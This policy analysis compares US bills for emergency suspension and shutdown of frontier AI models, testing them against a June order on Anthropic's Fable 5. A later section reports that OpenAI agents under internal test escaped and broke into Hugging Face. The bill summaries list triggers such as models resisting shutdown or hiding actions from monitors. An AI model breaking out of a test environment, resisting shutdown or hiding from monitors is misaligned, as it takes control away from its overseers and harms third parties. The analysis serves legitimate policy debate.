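Requiring equal treatment protects developers against political abuse, but a strict rule could backfire. If five models gave attackers the same help, officials would have to suspend all five or none, and might well choose none. A better rule would make officials run the same test on a model's closest rivals and explain any difference in treatment, so that a developer could challenge the explanation in court. Congress has just accepted a similar idea for building permits. A bill it sent to the President on 1 December lets applicants sue if they believe discriminatory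 government policies are delaying their applications, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its size, which the bill measures over the previous three years.

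| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum revenue | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also retain a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

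If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Breaking the reporting rules can cost $1 million per violation per day.

Critics often object that such laws entrench large firms, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. The tiers largely address this objection because the most expensive duties fall on the richest companies. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

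But the tiers don't apply to emergency orders, which could cover any frontier developer. A short time limit on these orders matters most to small firms, because a start-up might go bankrupt while its only model was suspended, whereas Google could keep selling its other models.

The bill also lets the official in charge raise its computing threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, someone may build a model as dangerous as Mythos 5 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

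#### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model whose development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time for this. A final order requires a full written finding.

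Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It must also identify any change the developer could make to remove the danger. Developers in Anthropic's position would no longer have to guess how to get the restrictions lifted.

The table applies the bill's deadlines to an order served on 12 June.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The provisional order takes effect | On service | 12 June |
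| Congress receives a copy | 3 days | 15 June |
| The developer may still ask for a hearing | 10 days | 22 June |
| The Secretary answers a request to lift the order | 14 days after the request | 26 June, if the developer asked at once |
| The Secretary rules after the hearing | 30 days after the request | 12 July, if the developer asked at once |
| The provisional order ends | 45 days at most | 27 July |
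| A final order ends unless renewed | 90 days after it is issued | 25 October at the latest |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the Secretary failed to rule in time, the provisional order would end after 45 days and the Secretary could not issue a final one. The Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

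A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Some developers might earn more than that by staying online, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

#### Gaps in the procedure

The bill's trigger, an "imminent" catastrophic risk, is easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a cyber weapon or a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime without real human oversight, or evading human control. The risk is "imminent" when it is "present or impending", but a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the word adds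 very little. The drafters could instead require a reasonable probability that the harm will happen before the developer can repair the model.

The bill would also weaken Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could find the same flaws. It excludes information that the public can get in similar form elsewhere, but not if the other source is an AI model. Developers therefore couldn't excuse their models by pointing to each other's. But the bill has no rule on comparable models, so the Secretary would be free to suspend just one of several equally dangerous models.

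The bill does only a little to address weak official expertise. It creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints and must consult but may overrule. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, which the Secretary has no duty to do. A provisional order never needs one. The independent verifiers would bring outside expertise and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But very large developers would have up to a year after the first verifier is licensed to retain one. Congress could partly address this weakness by requiring the Secretary to publish testing methods within 180 days, the deadline the bill sets for several other rules.

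Under the bill, no court could set aside a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except on a claim that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. Read literally, that exception does not cover a developer's claim that officials used a valid power to punish it for criticism. Current export law lets a judge hear such a claim on the first day, so for up to 45 days the bill could give a developer less protection from political abuse than it has now. The Secretary would also issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide when to lift the restrictions.

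The bill doesn't require the Secretary to start with the mildest measure. The Secretary may limit an order to certain users, purposes or safeguards, but may also suspend a model that a simple repair would make safe. A later provision partly corrects this by requiring the Secretary to lift any part of an order that the danger doesn't justify. Under the bill, if the problem had been limited to code, Anthropic could have asked Commerce to restore Fable 5 for translation and legal work, and would have received a written answer within 14 days.

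Finally, the Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed. This duty does not cover provisional orders, so if one simply expired after 45 days, the public might never learn why the model had disappeared.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced their bill on 23 July. H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would first make developers keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut down the whole system. No existing law guarantees that developers can do this, according to Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

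The second part lets the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The two bills differ on almost every element.

| Element | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $100 million in computing costs, and at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | Over 10²⁶ operations |
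| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A present or impending risk |
| Notice before an order | None required | Required unless the danger leaves no time |
| Measure | Proportionate to the incident | The Secretary's choice, but any unnecessary part must end |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Internal review | A petition within 48 hours and a decision within five days | A ruling within 30 days of a request for a hearing |
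| Court | Immediate access to the D.C. Circuit | Only after a final order, with a narrow exception |
| Published reasons | None | For final orders and decisions to lift an order |
| Equal treatment | No rule | No rule |
| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

Four kinds of incident would allow a Kill Switch order: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, a model hiding its capabilities or actions from its monitors, and a loss of control. These triggers are more specific than a "present" risk and leave officials less room to act on suspicion. They suit cases where a system misbehaves on its own, but not those where a criminal asks a model for help and it complies.

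The bill offers a better choice of measures. In writing its rules on shutdown capability, officials would have to consider slowing the service, removing one capability, and moving to an older version or a backup system, much as O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Officials would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. After an order, the company would have to notify users to the extent it could, and officials would verify that it had complied.

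The developer's appeal is weak because a petition automatically fails if the department doesn't answer it within five days, so officials lose nothing by ignoring it. The developer could go to court at once, but its model would stay offline unless a judge intervened. Because the order has no end date and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it, a developer could lose a model indefinitely without learning what to fix.

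The best parts of the two bills would fit together. The FRONTIER Act sets time limits and states the conditions for a model's return, and the Kill Switch Act requires proportionate action and provides early access to a judge. A combined bill would still need a rule on comparable models.

### The Senate draft and the superintelligence bills

Senate negotiators have considered a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, reported by Reuters in September, that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

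Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should test the models. No text has been published, so it is too early to judge the draft on notice, time limits or evidence. But the court challenge shows that they expected the power to need an outside check.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, goes much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break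 into secured systems, and to keep running despite attempts to shut it down.

A ban is in one sense more predictable than a case-by-case power, because it gives officials less discretion. But existing models may already have some of the abilities these criteria describe, to some degree. The ban's scope depends heavily on whether a model must meet every criterion or only some, and on how strong each ability must be. Developers would also not know when the pause would end, because that would depend on how quickly the government created the agency.

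### Testing the proposals on two real cases

A useful law would have governed the June order against Fable 5. It should also cover dangers like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities internally. The table summarises the results.

| Proposal | The June order | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
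| FRONTIER Act | Only if officials acted largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if the break-in showed a large enough risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Probably not |
| Senate draft | Unclear, because the model was already on sale | Probably not through the power to block releases |
| Sanders–Casar bills | Probably not, although they might have kept the models from being released | Possibly, if the pause covered tests of new models |

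#### The June order

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to governing the June order, because it tries to stop officials from using other powers to impose such a restriction. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Act's emergency power as the only way a federal official may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would bind even the President. An order made any other way would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it.

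But this protection depends on the reason for the order. In June, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, while Sacks cited a cyber weapon. In court, Anthropic would have quoted Sacks and Commerce Lutnick, and a judge would have had to decide which reason was a substantial part of the order.

Officials could then avoid the hearing and the time limits by claiming that the danger was less than catastrophic. To prevent this, Congress could apply the procedure to every federal order that takes a frontier model away from its users because of its capabilities or weak safeguards. Ordinary export controls on model weights could remain separate.

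Even under the bill's procedure, Commerce could have kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days. A 90-minute deadline might also have satisfied the notice requirement, because the bill sets no minimum. But Anthropic would have received, on the first day, the conditions for its models' return, and Commerce would have had to publish its reasons for lifting the order on 30 June.

The Kill Switch Act would not have applied, because nobody had reported a loss of control or a disaster, only a way to get past the safeguards. Fable 5 might also have failed the revenue test. The bill counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it went on sale in June 2026. Unless officials grouped it with Anthropic's older models or changed the definition by rule, the bill would have exempted it in its first months, when its dangers were least familiar. The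 bill also has no clause preventing Commerce from using export controls instead.

The Senate draft's power to block releases would fit a case like GPT-5.6 better than one like Fable 5. If senators want it to cover recalls, they need to add rules for customers who already depend on the model. The Sanders–Casar bills might have kept Mythos-class models off the market, but a ban on release is a poor guide to handling a flaw in a model that people already use lawfully.

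#### The break-in at Hugging Face

An order under the FRONTIER Act can cover development and internal use, so OpenAI could not have avoided one by saying the model was unreleased. Commerce would have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but the break-in itself would not have had to cause that much harm. Software shared on such a platform can end up in many companies' systems, which would support a finding of material risk, though OpenAI could have answered that it had already contained the agents.

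The bill's reporting duty would have applied more easily, because "loss of control" of a model counts as a critical incident with no exception for tests. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the duty might not have produced an earlier warning. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

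Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out two obstacles to applying the Kill Switch Act. An incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model.

Homeland Security would have a fair answer to the first obstacle. The bill says that red-teaming, a form of testing by simulated attack, takes place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The second obstacle is harder to overcome. Roll Call reports that the agent combined an existing GPT model with the unreleased one, so officials might have had authority over the existing model if it met the revenue test. But that would be an odd way to control the unreleased model, which was the more dangerous part.

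The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the gap. Lieu could close the gap by extending the bill to internal models and limiting the exception to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The power to block releases would not have stopped a test inside OpenAI, although a court might have found that the company broke the Senate draft's duty of care. A development pause could have prevented the test by stopping OpenAI from building the model. But it could also have kept researchers from studying how such agents misbehave, unless the law let them continue that research on older models.

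### What officials, companies and advocates want

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a stronger law two days before his company received the June order. According to Just Security, he wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also supports a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism. None of the bills fully offers that combination, since neither of the two detailed bills requires officials to treat comparable models alike.

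Critics of the June order disagree about the remedy. Just Security argues that improvised intervention shows the need for a regulatory system with a "more stable equilibrium". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on advanced chips for China while cutting allies off from the models. That inconsistency is a good argument for publishing the reasons for such orders.

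Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the order as a step towards political control of computing, but he also blamed Anthropic for inviting controls on frontier models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". If they are right that companies exaggerate the danger, officials could use a new shutdown power to recall a model over a public scare. That risk is a reason to require tests and a time limit, but a weaker reason to reject a law altogether, because officials showed with the June order that they will act without one.

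Several safety groups want the government to have more power, but with conditions. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the Kill Switch Act a "commonsense safeguard". ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests by its title that the group was less enthusiastic about the other House bill. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still wanted changes to the text.

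Others doubt that officials could control superintelligence with case-by-case orders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared its development to Russian roulette, and a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, AP reported on 4 December. If they are right, a recall may come too late, because a dangerous system could evade the shutdown or do irreversible harm first. That argument supports controls on development, but the models people already use still need recall rules.

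Some business leaders, as well as safety groups, support a power to halt models. One group of these leaders, Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

#### The case for self-policing

Trump prefers to let companies police themselves under the September accord. The White House has also opposed legal duties that are much milder than a recall. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill later died in the state Senate.

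The administration can argue that voluntary action is faster. Under the accord, companies should have an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. Developers would then have up to a year after the first verifier is licensed to retain one, so the wait could easily be 18 months.

But self-policing doesn't settle what happens when a company refuses a request, as the government says Anthropic did in June. An administration that wants to keep the option of compelling companies would be safer relying on a law designed for that purpose. Congress could keep the accord's audits and add a compulsory power for cases the audits can't resolve.

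#### One national rule or a floor for the states

The dispute most likely to delay a bill is over the states' power to regulate AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The technology industry has long wanted a single national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

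On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, which Politico says would also expand incident reports and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it is unclear whether the emergency-order section will change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

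Neither version, as described so far, clearly addresses state recalls. A state shutdown order is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report, so even the July text would probably allow the emergency powers that California's agency proposed in November. The bill's single procedure binds only federal officials, so a developer could satisfy Commerce and still have its model suspended by California. Congress could avoid this by letting states send evidence to the federal decision-maker and demand a quick answer, while leaving them control over what their own agencies use.

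### Prospects after the midterm elections

Neither House bill had passed its committees by late November. The Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. All the bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Lieu wants his bill to pass before then. His position improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. But the bill is still in committee, and a few weeks is very little time to pass it. He is drafting a separate bill on tests, audits and disclosure, and has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

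Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate agenda, so their September draft is a less reliable guide to the next bill. Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but would need at least four in the Senate to reach the 60 usually required to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, assuming every member voted and all Democrats supported it.

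Given those numbers, a narrow, bipartisan bill has a better chance of passing. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, and the Kill Switch Act has had a Republican cosponsor from the start. Purser told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", although members still had no consensus on which ideas should become law.

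A recall procedure could be easier to agree on than a full system of regulation, because it would limit officials as well as companies. Trump would have to give up some freedom to act as his administration did in June. In return, the same rules on notice, evidence and time limits would bind a later president who was more willing to shut models down.
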